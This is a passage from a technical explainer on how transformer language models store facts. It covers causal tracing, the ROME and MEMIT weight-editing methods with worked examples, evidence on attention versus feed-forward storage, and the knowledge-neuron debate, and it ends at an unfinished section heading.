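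Meng and colleagues separated these cases by restoring the clean hidden state at one layer, as before, while forcing the feed-forward blocks at that token to output the values they had in the corrupted run. Restoring the state then had no effect in the lowest layers but kept nearly all of its effect in higher ones. So a clean state low in the model helps only if the feed-forward blocks above it can process it, whereas a state from higher up already contains what the later tokens need. The researchers found no such transition when they froze the attention outputs instead.

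The severing test matters even more for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, because its traces show a strong effect of attention at the last subject token in the first layers. Meng and colleagues at first took this as a hint that attention weights play a larger part in storing facts in this model. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues later ran the test on GPT-J with 501 facts (*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, 2022). Freezing attention at the last subject token left the effects of the hidden states unchanged, while freezing the feed-forward blocks reduced them sharply up to layer 8. They concluded that the early attention probably assembles the pieces of the subject's name and doesn't recall facts about the subject.

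This is stronger evidence than the trace alone, but the test freezes everything the feed-forward blocks do at that token. If some of them help recognize that "Space" and "Needle" form one name, freezing them would also remove the answer, wherever the fact is stored.

### Deriving the rank-one edit

Meng and colleagues also tested whether overwriting a feed-forward layer's weights can change a single fact, using a method they called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

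ROME changes only $W$, the last matrix of one feed-forward block, and treats it as a linear memory. The key $k$ is the list of all the neurons' coefficients at the subject's last token, and the value $Wk$ is what the block adds to the hidden state. "Key" means something different in the neuron-by-neuron picture, where each neuron has its own key. In the earlier example with three neurons, the key for France in ROME's sense is (3, 0, 1).

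Let the columns of $K$ be all the keys the layer already stores and the columns of $V$ their values. The derivation assumes that training has left $W$ at the best least-squares fit, the matrix that minimizes $\lVert WK-V\rVert^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$WKK^{\top}=VK^{\top}$$

The edited matrix $\hat W$ should keep this error as small as possible while also mapping the new key $k_*$ exactly to the new value $v_*$. Adding this constraint with a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ gives

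$$\hat WKK^{\top}=VK^{\top}+\Lambda k_*^{\top}$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes $V$, which nobody knows. With $C=KK^{\top}$, and with $\Lambda$ chosen so that $\hat Wk_*=v_*$, the result is

$$\hat W=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The added term is a column vector times a row vector, a matrix of rank one, which gives the method its name. For any other key $k$, the block's output changes by

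$$(\hat W-W)\,k=(v_*-Wk_*)\;\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The fraction is 1 for the edited key. For every other key, it gives the share of the edit that the key also receives.

The stored keys are also unknown, but the formula needs only $C$, and multiplying $C$ by a constant doesn't change the result. Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from 100,000 key vectors they collected by running the model on Wikipedia text.

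For example, suppose we apply the formula to a memory with two neurons and two channels, where $W$ is the identity matrix, so each value equals its key. The first channel raises the score of "Paris" and the second raises the score of "Rome". The Eiffel Tower's key is (1, 0), which favours "Paris", and the Colosseum's is (0, 1), which favours "Rome". The Louvre's key, (0.8, 0.6), overlaps more with the Eiffel Tower's than with the Colosseum's, so it also favours "Paris".

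To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome we set $v_*=(0,1)$, so that $v_*-Wk_*=(-1,1)$. If $C$ is the identity matrix, then

$$\hat W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The Colosseum's key is orthogonal to the edited key, so its output doesn't change. The Louvre's key has an overlap of 0.8 with the edited key, so it receives 80 percent of the edit, which changes the Louvre's location to Rome as well.

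The matrix $C$ is there to prevent such accidents. Suppose we estimate it from two keys, those of the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre. Then

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1.64&0.48\\0.48&0.36\end{pmatrix},\qquad C^{-1}k_*=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1.33\end{pmatrix}$$

The vector $C^{-1}k_*$ is orthogonal to the Louvre's key, so the edited model still outputs Paris as the Louvre's location. But the Colosseum was not in the sample, and the edit changes the location the model outputs for it.

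| Key | Before the edit | After, with $C$ the identity | After, with $C$ from the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower (1, 0) | (1, 0), Paris | (0, 1), Rome | (0, 1), Rome |
| Colosseum (0, 1) | (0, 1), Rome | (0, 1), Rome | (1.33, −0.33), Paris |
| Louvre (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6), Paris | (0, 1.4), Rome | (0.8, 0.6), Paris |

Real keys have thousands of entries (14,336 in Llama 3.1 8B), which leaves far more room to avoid collisions. The edit still protects the kinds of text that went into $C$ and may disturb others.

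In a real model, the experimenter also has to find $k_*$ and $v_*$. For $k_*$, ROME feeds the model the subject's name after several random prefixes and averages the neurons' coefficients at the name's last token. For $v_*$, it uses gradient descent to search for a vector that makes the model answer "Rome" when that vector replaces the block's output at the same token. A penalty on changes to the completion of "Eiffel Tower is a" helps preserve the model's description of the subject as a tower.

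### What the edited models answered

Because the search picks $v_*$ to produce "Rome" on this prompt, success on the same prompt proves very little. The informative tests use rewordings of the prompt and prompts about related subjects. For these, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Rome. An edit succeeds on a prompt about the edited subject if the new answer becomes more probable than the true one, and on a prompt about a related subject, such as the Louvre, if the true answer remains more probable.

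Across 7,500 separate edits to layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, ROME succeeded on nearly every original prompt and on 96 percent of rewordings. The model preferred the true answer for 75 percent of neighbours, compared with 78 percent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer succeeded on every original prompt and on 88 percent of rewordings, but the model then preferred the true answer for only 40 percent of neighbours. When the researchers limited how far fine-tuning could move each weight, that figure rose to 70 percent, but success on rewordings fell to 49 percent.

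The edited model also used the new fact when completing sentences that weren't directly about it. After an edit that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model completed "The Eiffel Tower is right across from" with "St. Peter's Basilica in Rome, Italy". Meng and colleagues compared this with an edit to attention weights in layer 33, near the centre of the late layers where attention had its effect. The attention-edited model repeated "Rome" on the original prompt but elsewhere still described the tower as a symbol of France. The comparison favours feed-forward layers, but it isn't a fair one, because the attention edit used constrained fine-tuning in a late layer, whereas ROME used a tailored formula at the subject.

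When the researchers varied the location of the ROME edit, it worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, which agrees with the trace. However, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) later challenged the link between traced layers and the best layers to edit. ROME's edits also work in only one direction, so editing the model to place the Space Needle in another city does not change its answer when the prompt names the city and asks for the landmark.

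### Thousands of edits at once

ROME inserts one fact at a time, and the damage from successive edits accumulates. On GPT-J, its scores began to fall at 32 consecutive edits. The 2022 follow-up therefore introduced MEMIT, which calculates many edits together and spreads them over the layers identified in the severing test (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J).

For each fact, MEMIT searches for a change to the last subject token's hidden state at layer 8 that makes the model give the new answer. It then edits layers 3 to 8 in order. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what is still missing, layer 5 a quarter, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. If every layer delivers exactly its share, each contributes one sixth of the total. MEMIT recomputes the keys after editing each layer because an edit to one feed-forward layer changes the inputs to all the layers above it,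 as *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) explains.

Within a layer, the update for all the facts together is

$$\Delta=RK_1^{\top}\,(C_0+K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the new keys, and the columns of $R$ are the changes that this layer should make to their values. $C_0$ is the average of $kk^{\top}$ over Wikipedia text, multiplied by a weight (15,000 for GPT-J). Unlike ROME, MEMIT doesn't force any new fact to fit exactly. For a single fact, its update is ROME's multiplied by $s/(1+s)$, where $s=k_*^{\top}C_0^{-1}k_*$. A larger weight on the old keys makes $s$ smaller, so the layer keeps more of its old associations and stores less of the new fact.

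Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 false facts into GPT-J with each method.

| GPT-J after 10,000 edits | New answer preferred, original prompts | New answer preferred, rewordings | True answer preferred, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 15% | 18% | 84% |
| MEMIT | 99% | 89% | 74% |
| ROME, one fact after another | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 99% | 77% | 47% |

ROME's scores of 50 percent are no better than chance, and the fine-tuned model's text had become highly repetitive. MEMIT also worked on GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, with scores of 97, 82 and 71 percent. It could also add true facts. Inserting the constellations of 289 stars raised GPT-J's accuracy on them from 53 to 86 percent. Edits to late feed-forward layers did considerably worse, as did edits to early or late attention layers. The attention result partly answers the objection that the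 earlier comparison had tried editing attention only in a late layer.

None of these scores measures abilities unrelated to the edited facts. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured such abilities in *Moir*, using the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. After 2,000 MEMIT edits, the model still produced about 92 percent of the tokens in the new answers. But its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had dropped from 78 to 4 percent, and its success rate on short programming tasks from 61 percent to less than 1 percent. They attributed these losses to estimating $C_0$ from Wikipedia, which protects encyclopedic text but not mathematics or code. When they estimated $C_0$ from text the model had generated, accuracy on GSM8K after 2,000 edits was 37.5 percent. The edited weights also serve mathematics and programming, so editing them has wider effects than the CounterFact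 scores suggest.

### Traces of newer models

Repeating the experiments on current open models has mostly given the same results. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) traced Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, and ran both versions of the severing test. They chose to edit layers 3 to 10, where the effects of severing the feed-forward blocks and severing attention differed most. A MEMIT edit to those layers made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris.

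They then compared the model's internal features before and after the edit, using a method related to the sparse autoencoder. As expected, new features appeared at the last subject token in layers 7 to 10, where the edit had changed the weights. A feature in layer 17 that promotes "Italy" also became active at the subject, and features linked to Paris and the Louvre disappeared from the end of the prompt. So the layers above the edit, whose weights were unchanged, processed the altered vector much as they would process the vector for a building in Rome.

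Kwon and colleagues traced Llama 3.1 8B with 100 prompts. They measured the share of the lost probability that each restored vector brings back:

$$\frac{P_{\text{restored}}-P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}}-P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

At the last subject token, this share peaked in layer 4 of 32, at 0.34 in the instruction-tuned model and 0.28 in the base model. They selected layers 3 to 8 of the instruction-tuned model for editing. In OLMo 2 7B, another open model, the share peaked at about a third, in layer 11 or 12. These averages come from only 51 to 62 prompts per model, because on the other prompts the noise barely lowered the probability of the right answer. The experiments also restored whole hidden states, so the peak at layer 4 may show where the vector comes to identify the subject rather than where the model recalls the fact.

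Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, make the missing comparison in the closely related Llama 3 8B by restoring feed-forward and attention outputs separately. The early effect at the last subject token came mainly from the feed-forward layers, and knocking out those layers confirmed the location. In Qwen 2.5 7B, early attention layers also contributed. Park and Jo found the same site, with weaker and more diffuse peaks, in two masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in blanked-out tokens and can attend in both directions. This shows that the pattern is not specific to models that predict the next token.

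### The inference to storage

A 2026 survey, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, still presents Meng and colleagues' account of recall. In this account, the early layers combine the pieces of a name at its last token. The feed-forward layers in the early to middle part of the model use the resulting vector as a key and add the information that training has associated with that subject. Attention heads in the upper layers then carry the relevant information to the end of the prompt.

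The case for feed-forward storage is strongest when tracing and editing support each other. Restoring feed-forward outputs at the subject brings back the answer, and freezing them blocks it, so the answer depends on what those layers compute there. Computing "Seattle" from a vector that identifies the Space Needle requires information that isn't in the prompt, and the obvious place for it is the weights of the layers that do the computing. When an edit to one feed-forward matrix moves the tower to Rome, the new location carries over to rewordings and to sentences about the tower's surroundings, while most neighbouring facts stay as they were. If the information were elsewhere, we might expect the edit to do no more than make the model repeat "Rome" on the edited prompt. On this argument, the feed-forward layers hold the associations, and attention only moves them.

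The argument assumes that a successful overwrite proves the old fact was in the same place. This may not hold, because $v_*$ can be any vector that makes the model answer "Rome", and a strong enough vector at the subject could outweigh a fact stored elsewhere in the model.

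## The view that attention layers also store and extract facts

If an edit to a feed-forward layer can outweigh a fact stored elsewhere in the model, the attention layers are the obvious other place to look. Researchers who stress the role of attention make two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that attention extracts facts. In this account, a feed-forward layer has already written "Seattle" into the hidden state at "Needle", and an attention head carries it to the end of the prompt. The second is that attention weights store facts. Here the head receives a vector that only identifies the Space Needle, and the head's matrices turn this into a vector that favours "Seattle".

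A head can do either. If $W_O$ is its part of the output matrix, the head adds to position $t$

$$\sum_{s\le t} a_{t,s}\,W_O W_V\,x_s$$

In the earlier toy example, France is (1, 1, 0, 0), Italy is (1, −1, 0, 0), and the last two channels raise the scores of "Paris" and "Rome". If $W_OW_V$ keeps the last two channels and deletes the others, the head outputs nothing for France until a feed-forward block has written to the "Paris" channel. If $W_OW_V$ instead copies the second channel into the third and its negative into the fourth, the head outputs (0, 0, 1, −1) for France and (0, 0, −1, 1) for Italy, so its weights store both capitals. Knocking out either head would make "Paris" less likely, so a knockout can't distinguish the two kinds of head.

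### Extraction at the end of the prompt

The standard account of extraction comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 CounterFact prompts for each that the model completed correctly. In their account, feed-forward layers first add many of the subject's attributes to the vector at the last subject token. Information about the relation then moves to the last token of the prompt, where attention heads extract the requested attribute.

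To test the enrichment step, the researchers treated the hidden state at the last subject token as if it were the model's final hidden state and converted it into a ranking of the vocabulary. Ignoring common words, they counted how many of the top 50 words occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top words in layer 40 of GPT-2 XL include "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share of related words rose through the layers to nearly 50 percent. When the researchers zeroed ten consecutive early feed-forward outputs at that token, the share in layer 40 fell by about 88 percent. Zeroing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30 percent.

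To test how information reaches the last token, they set chosen attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which reduces the corresponding weights to zero, in nine neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL or five of GPT-J. Blocking attention from the last token to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking its attention to the other words lowered the probability by 35 to 45 percent, with the strongest effect in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last token before information about the subject.

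The evidence for extraction is that in 68 percent of prompts, at least one attention layer's output at the last token had the model's final answer as its top word, compared with 31 percent for feed-forward layers. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the attention-layer figure to 30 percent. When extraction occurred, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the heads did more than copy the strongest signal.

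Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found evidence that recalling a fact involves more than a single lookup. They calculated how much each head adds to the score of each word and which tokens that contribution comes from, mainly using Pythia 2.8B, an open research model, and a small set of handwritten prompts. Some heads read almost entirely from the subject and extract the same kind of attribute whatever the question is. For example, one promotes "basketball" even when the prompt is about which country Michael Jordan is from. Other heads read almost entirely from the relation and promote many countries at once, regardless of the subject, and mixed heads do both. The feed-forward layers at the last token also promote countries in general, without raising the correct one above the others.

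The answer comes from the sum of the heads' outputs. Suppose the prompt asks for the Colosseum's country, the subject heads add 2 to the scores of "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation heads add 2 to the scores of "Italy" and "Spain". If these are the only three words, "Italy" gets a probability of 79 percent. With either group of heads alone, it would get 47 percent and tie with a wrong answer. The relation heads contribute as much to "Italy" as the subject heads do, but their output would be the same if the prompt asked for the Eiffel Tower's country. A component can therefore contribute a lot to an answer without storing the fact.

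These models are now old, but later work supports the claim that attention layers extract facts. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) compares GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B before and after successful edits with four methods, including ROME and MEMIT. The middle and late attention layers carried most of the shift towards the new answer. ROME and MEMIT change only feed-forward weights, so attention can dominate the last step of recall even when the new fact entered through a feed-forward layer. But the steps may be less neatly ordered in newer models. According to *ACE* (2025), attention in Qwen3-8B helps recall by activating progressively deeper feed-forward layers.

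### Whether attention weights can hold facts

Geva and colleagues also looked for facts in the attention weights. They multiplied the embeddings of the subject's tokens by each head's $W_OW_V$ and ranked the words that the result promotes. In 30 percent of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39 percent in GPT-J, a head had the answer among its top ten words for one of the subject's tokens. In GPT-2 XL, these subject-to-answer mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and the heads that came up most often contained hundreds of them.

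This is the most direct evidence that trained attention weights contain facts. But as Geva and colleagues acknowledge, the calculation gives the head a raw embedding, whereas a head in layer 30 receives a vector that 29 layers have altered. The model may therefore not use the mapping, even though the weights contain it.

Attention could hold facts in principle. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti prove this for a single-layer transformer. In their task, the input contains one subject token and one relation token among noise tokens, and the model has to name the answer for that pair. With $S$ subjects and $R$ relations, there are $SR$ facts to store, and each relation has at most $D$ possible answers.

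In the version without a feed-forward block, the queries and keys pick out the subject and the relation from the noise. The product $W_OW_V$ then maps each subject to the sum of all its answers and each relation to the sum of all its possible answers. "France" thus promotes Paris and the French president, while "capital" promotes Paris, Rome and Berlin, and only Paris receives both contributions. This is the arithmetic of the Colosseum example, built into the weights of an attention layer. It works with high probability if, ignoring logarithms and constants,

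$$d\gtrsim \max(R,D),\qquad H\,d_{\text{head}}\gtrsim S+R$$

where $d$ is the width of the hidden state and $H$ the number of heads. In the version with a feed-forward block, attention only passes on the sum of the subject's and the relation's vectors, and the block maps this sum to the answer. The number of feed-forward weights then has to grow with the number of facts, $m\,d\gtrsim SR$ for $m$ neurons. The condition on $H\,d_{\text{head}}$ remains, because attention still has to find the two tokens.

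Which version needs fewer parameters depends on the facts. For example, 1,000 subjects and 10 relations with 100 possible answers each make 10,000 facts. The feed-forward store needs $md$ to be about 10,000. The attention store needs a width of 100 and a total head width of 1,010, whose product is 101,000, about ten times as much. With 100 relations instead of 10, the two products are about equal.

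When the researchers trained such models on 1,024 random facts, they could trade feed-forward weights for attention weights and keep accuracy near 100 percent, as long as attention stayed above its minimum size. The proof and the experiment both concern one layer and an artificial task. Nichani, Lee and Bietti leave open whether large language models use similar constructions, and whether it is possible to tell if a given fact is stored in attention or in a feed-forward layer.

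Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured the capacity of deeper models trained on ordinary sentences. They invented up to 20 million people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, and trained models from scratch on their biographies. Excluding the name, each person's details contain 47.6 bits of information. GPT-2 models with rotary position encoding stored about 2 bits per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times. At that rate, 100 million parameters can store the records of about 3.8 million people.

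Allen-Zhu and Li then shrank the feed-forward layers by a factor of four or removed them. After 1,000 exposures, the models still stored about 2 bits per parameter, so attention layers can store facts as efficiently as complete transformers do. A model without feed-forward layers still holds fewer facts in total, because it has far fewer parameters at the same width and depth. After only 100 exposures, shrinking the feed-forward layers again made little difference, but removing them reduced the capacity per parameter by more than a factor of 1.5. Attention seems to need more repetition to learn a fact, which suggests that feed-forward layers have the advantage for rarer facts. The experiment doesn't show how a model with both kinds of layer divides its facts between them.

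Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) address that question more directly in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* by freezing parts of a small Llama-style transformer at their random starting values. The two-layer model had to memorize 262,144 random key-value pairs, each containing 9 bits of information.

| What training could change | Pairs memorized | Trainable parameters | Bits per trainable parameter |
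|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 790,400 | 2.98 |
| Everything except queries and keys | 69% | 724,352 | 2.25 |
| Everything except a fixed random mixing of positions, in place of attention weights | 67% | 724,736 | 2.18 |
| Everything except the feed-forward layers | 19% | 394,880 | 1.13 |

Freezing the feed-forward layers reduced memorization by far the most. Training the queries and keys added only 9 percent more trainable parameters but raised the share of memorized pairs from 69 to 100 percent. Dong and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward layers do most of the memorizing and that attention works together with them.

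However, in these experiments "random attention" means that only the attention pattern is random. The value matrices, where Nichani, Lee and Bietti's construction stores its facts, were still trained in every version. The result is therefore little evidence about whether attention stores anything. The last row is more relevant because attention is fully trainable, but the random feed-forward layers stay in the model and may interfere. This could partly explain why the figure is lower than the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li found without feed-forward layers.

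### Early attention in Qwen models

The main evidence that some ordinary language models rely on attention to store facts comes from *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025). They tested 17 models: five from the GPT family, three Llama models, five Qwen 2.5 models, and four that DeepSeek made by further training Qwen or Llama models on the output of its R1 model. For each experiment, they used 100 CounterFact prompts that the model completed correctly, and they focused on the last token of the subject.

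The first experiments used restoration, as in causal tracing. In most GPT and Llama models, restoring early feed-forward outputs had the largest effect. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B and the DeepSeek model based on it, restoring early attention outputs also had a strong effect, concentrated in the fourth layer. Across the Qwen family, both feed-forward and attention layers contributed.

The researchers then ran the severing test on the layers where each effect was most concentrated. The table gives the share of the restoration effect that disappeared when the attention or feed-forward layers kept their corrupted outputs.

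| Model | Attention severed | Feed-forward severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0% | 84% |

On this test, Qwen looks almost the same as Llama, and attention hardly matters in either.

In their last experiment, Choe and colleagues zeroed the attention or feed-forward outputs at the last subject token in five consecutive layers. They then counted how many of the model's top 50 words resembled words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, a looser version of Geva and colleagues' measure. Zeroing the early attention outputs caused a large drop in this count in most Qwen models. Choe and colleagues conclude that these models store many of their facts in early attention layers and that editing methods should target those layers.

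The family pattern has exceptions. Early attention also mattered in the restoration test on GPT-2 Large and in the knockout test on Llama 3.2 3B, although the restoration test on that Llama model had shown no clear effect of attention. One DeepSeek model, with 7 billion parameters, gave inconsistent results. The researchers compared the models' feed-forward width, number of heads, type of attention, tokenizer and vocabulary size, but none of these explained the differences.

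Park and Jo found early attention to be only secondary to the feed-forward layers in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Dream, a masked diffusion model that started from Qwen's weights. The DeepSeek models also mostly resemble the models they started from, so a model's pattern seems to persist through a good deal of further training.

### Why the tests disagree

Choe and colleagues trust the knockout over the severing test. They argue that information can take another route when the experimenter severs attention in a few layers, so the test understates what attention does. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) makes their argument more plausible. It reports a search for alternative sequences of layers that can process an entity and still produce the right fact. The search succeeded in 80 percent of cases for a Llama model and 83 percent for a Qwen model.

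But a simpler explanation is consistent with all the test results. Early attention at "Needle" may only fetch the word "Space", so that the feed-forward layers can recognize the name. Restoring the clean attention output would then give those layers the full name again, and zeroing it would leave them with "Needle" alone, so both would have a large effect. In the severing test, a hidden state restored from above the first few layers would already contain the full name. The model would no longer need attention to fetch "Space", but it would still need the feed-forward layers to find the city. Meng and colleagues explained their GPT-J results in the same way.

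Research on how models reassemble split words supports this reading. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that attention from the second piece of a word to the first is high in the first two or three layers and then falls by up to 90 percent. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separated the roles of attention and feed-forward layers by splitting words that Llama 2 7B normally reads as one token. The model reconstructs "poor" well from "po" and "or", but reconstructs "error" badly from "err" and "or". Because the second piece is the same in both words, the model can distinguish them there only by using attention to draw on the first piece. Copying the attention output of one early layer from successful runs into failed ones closed 53 percent of the gap in how well the model reconstructed the word.

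They also compared words that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food". Copying the attention output closed 1 percent of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output of the same layer closed 53 percent. So attention passes on a small signal about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward layer combines it with the later one. Busigin and Pinter found this pattern in twelve models. In the models with rotary position encoding, this took one to five layers, which is also where early attention matters in Qwen. Their experiments cover only single English words, and combining the words in "Space Needle" may work somewhat differently.

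Choe and colleagues tested this kind of explanation with 100 prompts whose subjects are single tokens, so there was no name to assemble. Restoring early attention outputs in Qwen still had a strong effect. This counts against name assembly as the whole explanation, but it doesn't establish that attention stores facts. A head can attend to its own position, so the clean attention output at a one-token name can include a transformed copy of the name's own vector. Restoring that output can therefore identify the subject in the corrupted run, even if no attention weight holds a fact about it.

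The severing test can also miss facts stored in attention heads, because the other tokens of the name remain corrupted. If a head at "Tower" read "Eiffel" and wrote "Paris", the fact would be in that head's weights. But the head would be reading a corrupted "Eiffel", so severing it would have almost no effect. Severing attention on prompts with one-token subjects would avoid the problem, because the restored token would be the whole name, but Choe and colleagues report only restoration effects for those prompts. Name assembly is the likelier explanation for most of the early attention effect, given what Busigin and Pinter found, but it doesn't explain why the effect is so much stronger in Qwen than in Llama, which also has to assemble names.

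Editing methods reflect both readings. *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (2025) traces Qwen 2.5 7B, finds that the contribution of attention peaks in the first five layers, and edits the attention output matrix as a second memory alongside the feed-forward layers. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) argues that an association installed in attention can't be kept local, because what attention writes at one position is a mixture of what it reads at others. If we change what a head writes when it reads "Eiffel", the change can reach every later token that attends to "Eiffel" through that head, whatever the sentence is about. This makes attention an awkward place for a person to insert a fact, but training adjusts all the weights together and doesn't have to keep each fact in one place.

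## Whether single neurons hold facts

Researchers who think feed-forward layers hold facts disagree about how small a fact's location can be. In the earlier toy example, one neuron held the fact that Paris is the capital of France, and overwriting its value vector changed only that fact. If trained models worked this way, we could inspect and correct them one neuron at a time.

### Knowledge neurons in BERT

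In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for neurons that hold facts in BERT, an early Google model that fills in blanked-out words. Their version had 12 layers with 3,072 feed-forward neurons each. They gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and examined the neurons at the position of the blank.

To score a neuron, they used a method called integrated gradients. They first recorded the neuron's normal activation on the prompt, $\bar w$. They then set the neuron to one twentieth of that value, two twentieths, and so on up to the full value. At each step they computed the gradient, which is how fast the probability of "Dublin" rises as the activation rises. The score is the average of the 20 gradients multiplied by $\bar w$, which approximates

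$$\mathrm{Attr}(w)=\bar w\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar w)}{\partial w}\,d\alpha$$

where $P(\cdot)$ is the probability of the right answer when the neuron has the given value.

The averaging is needed because the gradient at the full activation can be misleading. Suppose the probability is $\sigma(4w-2)$, where $w$ is the neuron's activation and is normally 2. The probability is 12 percent when the activation is 0 and 99.8 percent when it is 2, so the neuron has a large effect. But the curve is almost flat at 2, so the gradient there times the activation is only 0.02, while the integral gives 0.88.

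A neuron can also score highly because it responds to the grammar or wording of one prompt. Dai and colleagues therefore kept only neurons that scored at least a fifth of the maximum on most rewordings of the same fact. Across 27,738 facts, they found an average of 4.1 "knowledge neurons" per fact, mostly in the top layers. That average reflects their method, because they adjusted the filter for each relation until the average was between two and five. Two facts with the same relation, such as two facts about capitals, shared 1.2 of these neurons on average, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09.

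Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 percent on average (for example, from 50 to about 35 percent). Doubling their activations raised it by 31 percent. For neurons selected by activation alone, both interventions changed the probability by less than 2 percent.

However, the drop under suppression was to be expected, because the researchers had selected neurons whose removal hurts the answer. The integral of a gradient is the change in the function, so a neuron's score equals $P(\bar w)-P(0)$, the probability lost when that neuron alone is set to zero.

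The neurons had an average activation of 0.49 on web sentences that mentioned both the subject and the answer, with the answer blanked out, and 0.02 on sentences that mentioned only the subject. The researchers also tried to change facts by subtracting the old answer's embedding from the neurons' value vectors and adding eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer then ranked first in 34 percent of cases, but never did when they edited random neurons instead.

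These results connect the neurons to facts, but they come from the position where BERT produces its answer. A neuron there could hold the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, or it could strengthen an answer that earlier layers had already supplied.

### Grammar neurons and a test on GPT-2

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar. They used sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", where the noun determines whether the missing word is "those" or "that". In BERT, the search found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". It found the plural neuron for every noun paired with a plural word. Both neurons were in the same top layers as the neurons for facts, and the search singled them out about as sharply.

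Zeroing the plural neuron also made "two", "both" and "several" less likely, although the search had not included these words. It had the same effect on "scattered", which occurs more often with plural nouns but can also go with a singular one ("scattered rioting"). Niu and colleagues infer that the neurons reflect how often words occur together rather than a rule of grammar. They call what feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" and say these are not knowledge.

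Part of this disagreement is about what "knowledge" means. Niu and colleagues say a model that knows a fact should be able to apply it to synonyms and in reverse. ROME edits failed that test too. After an edit made GPT-2 XL answer that people with a toothache should see a lawyer, it still answered that people with "tooth pain" should see a dentist. If parametric knowledge is only what a model can state from its weights, a narrow association between "toothache" and "dentist" counts.

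Their other objection, which doesn't depend on definitions, is that changing these neurons often fails to change the model's answer. Suppressing the grammar neurons reversed at most 5.2 percent of the model's choices between the right word and the wrong one. For facts, they cite tests on two newer models in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 2 to 48 percent of cases. So the neurons influence the answer, but the rest of the model usually determines it.

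Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, goes further and argues that knowledge neurons store no facts. Using the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters), Balogh took the 20 highest-scoring neurons in the last feed-forward layer for each of 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons appeared in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, whether the answer was "Paris" or "Jupiter". Zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average, and it rose on 17 of the 20 prompts. Balogh argues that these neurons promote common words such as "the", so removing them makes the answer already supplied by earlier layers more likely.

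This replication covers only one small model, one layer and 20 prompts. Balogh doesn't describe filtering neurons across rewordings, a step Dai and colleagues added to remove neurons that respond to something other than the fact. Without that step, general-purpose neurons are likely to dominate the list. The 8-point rise is also strange, because under the original formula, zeroing a single neuron with a high positive score lowers the probability. Interactions among the 20 neurons could explain the rise, as could a difference in how Balogh computed or ranked the scores. BERT may also work differently, as Balogh acknowledges.

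Balogh's other experiment fits the view that facts enter earlier. The combined output of nearly all the last layer's neurons placed the right word in its top ten for only 18 of 160 factual prompts. It succeeded for "300,000 km per second", where the wording leaves little choice, but ranked "Paris" 6,092nd for the capital of France. This result is compatible with Meng and colleagues' finding that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model store facts.

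### One fact across many neurons

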